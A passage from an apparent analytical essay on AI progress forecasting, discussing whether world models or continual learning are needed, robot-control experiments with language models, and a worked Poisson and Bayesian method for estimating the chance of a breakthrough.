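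A breakthrough in learning could, in turn, make the horizon jump above its trend, because an agent that learned permanently from its mistakes would probably manage much longer tasks. Long-horizon capability is therefore mostly independent of advances in video and complementary to advances in perception, while long-horizon capability and learning on the job come close to depending on each other.

### Whether something new is needed

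Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that predicting text can't produce an adequate understanding of the physical world. He wants AI to learn a world model from observation and use it to plan. He thinks the model should predict a simplified description of a scene, so he isn't arguing for better video generators. In his view, predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

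In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) lists LeCun among those who doubted that language models understood causes and physical behaviour well enough to control robots. The results from AMP1 and Fable 5.2 count against the strong form of that doubt, but less so where a robot has to react quickly. Berman and colleagues calculate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, while the models they tested made fewer than one. None of the models could get a fallen humanoid robot to stand up, even when the simulation was paused while the model thought. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 finished a set of robot-dog tasks about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team, but struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

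Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In interviews in 2025 and early 2026, he said that current systems lacked continual learning, long-term planning and consistent performance, and that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed in addition to larger models. Planning and consistency, which time horizons and reliability tests are meant to measure, have both improved since. Continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, is harder to judge.

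In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel gave the lack of continual learning as his main reason for doubting short timelines, though he later moved his forecast to earlier dates. He compared using AI models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing better instructions for the next. No instructions would be good enough, because people learn to play by practising.

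Bagherieh and colleagues tried nearly the same method with robots, and it worked better than the comparison suggests. They gave Opus 5.5 a folder for notes and code but did not change the model. It practised each RoboDojo task up to 48 times and was told only whether each attempt had passed. In a task based on mahjong, it compared a failed attempt with a successful one, worked out that the tile had to stand the right way up, and wrote that down. Across all 42 tasks, its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. A single pass through the tasks, with one attempt at each, raised the rate to 57.6%, and practice on earlier tasks helped even with those it had not yet tried.

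Opus 5.5's notes passed on only part of its skill. With them, the smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 42.7%, up from 19.8% with its own notes but still about half of Opus's 84.1%. Opus's score also comes from the best of five rounds of practice on each task, or up to 240 attempts, each ending with a clear verdict. Employees rarely get that many attempts or such clear feedback. Andon Labs, which runs the simulated vending business, reports through thezvi that Fable 5.2 struggled with memory there. Written notes may therefore be enough for short tasks that an agent can repeat, but it is unclear whether they can replace a year of experience in a job.

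Others expect present methods to be enough. Alex Albert of Anthropic wrote, as quoted by thezvi, that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Isola adds that this route will probably move fastest because language models already have mature infrastructure and can run any robot with an internet connection, whereas world models and continual learning are still competing research bets. Wiedemer and colleagues are also optimistic about existing methods, but expect video models to do for vision what language models did for text.

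The robot results support this group more than any other evidence here. But success on slow tabletop tasks doesn't show whether the same methods will handle fast movement or learning that builds up over months.

### Forecasting without a trend line

A forecaster who has no trend can start from how often comparable breakthroughs have happened. Suppose the count begins after 2012, when a neural network's success in image recognition set off the current era, and includes three changes in method: the transformer design in 2017, the few-shot learning of GPT-3 in 2020, and large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024. Three in 14 years is a rate of 0.21 a year. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

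1 − e^(−0.21 × *n*)

or about 47% for three years. The answer depends on what counts. Leaving out GPT-3 lowers it to 35%, and adding diffusion and training from human feedback raises it to 66%. The list also contains only successes that people recognised afterwards, and it gives the chance of some breakthrough, not of a particular one.

Breakthroughs usually appear in research before they have much practical effect. Researchers proposed diffusion in 2015, about seven years before it became the standard way to generate images, and they published work on written reasoning more than two years before the first models that relied on it. A forecaster can therefore list the results that should appear early if an advance is coming and watch for them.

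| Early sign | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Drawing helps a model with hard problems as well as easy ones | Zhu and colleagues found unreliable help on harder puzzles |
| Facts that a model learned only from pictures appear in its written answers | Li and colleagues found answers near chance without extra training |
| General video models follow rules over dozens of steps | Newman and colleagues found a sharp fall at 12 steps |
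| Controllers built on world models beat general models at robot tasks | Bagherieh and colleagues found the reverse |
| Agents keep improving over months in a real job | Only short, repeatable tasks have produced good evidence |

Most of these results come from open or older models, so a company could be further ahead than the table suggests.

The last step is to split the forecast into parts that people can debate separately. One example is the forecast that, by the end of 2029, a general model that generates pictures or video while it reasons will beat the same model limited to text on a set of hard planning tasks, at equal cost. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

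Start with the 47% chance of some breakthrough in three years, and suppose there is a 40% chance that it would be of this kind. That gives 19%. Now suppose that agents can do long research projects alone by the end of 2027, and that this doubles the speed of research for the remaining two years. The three years then contain five years' worth of research, which raises the chance to 26%. If the agents have a 50% chance of arriving on time, the overall estimate is

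0.5 × 26% + 0.5 × 19% = 23%

Raising the chance that the agents arrive from 20% to 80% raises the estimate only from 20% to 25%. Changing the 40% to 20% lowers the estimate to 11%, and changing it to 60% raises the estimate to 34%. In this example, two people who disagree completely about when agents will master long research tasks should still give similar forecasts for visual reasoning, unless they also disagree about whether it is a promising idea.

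An early sign should then change the estimate by an amount fixed in advance. Suppose the forecaster expects that drawing will be shown to help with hard puzzles by the end of 2027 in 60% of the futures where the event happens, and in 10% of those where it doesn't. If the sign appears, the estimate rises from 23% to

(0.23 × 0.6) / (0.23 × 0.6 + 0.77 × 0.1) = 64%

If 2027 ends without it, the estimate falls to about 12%.
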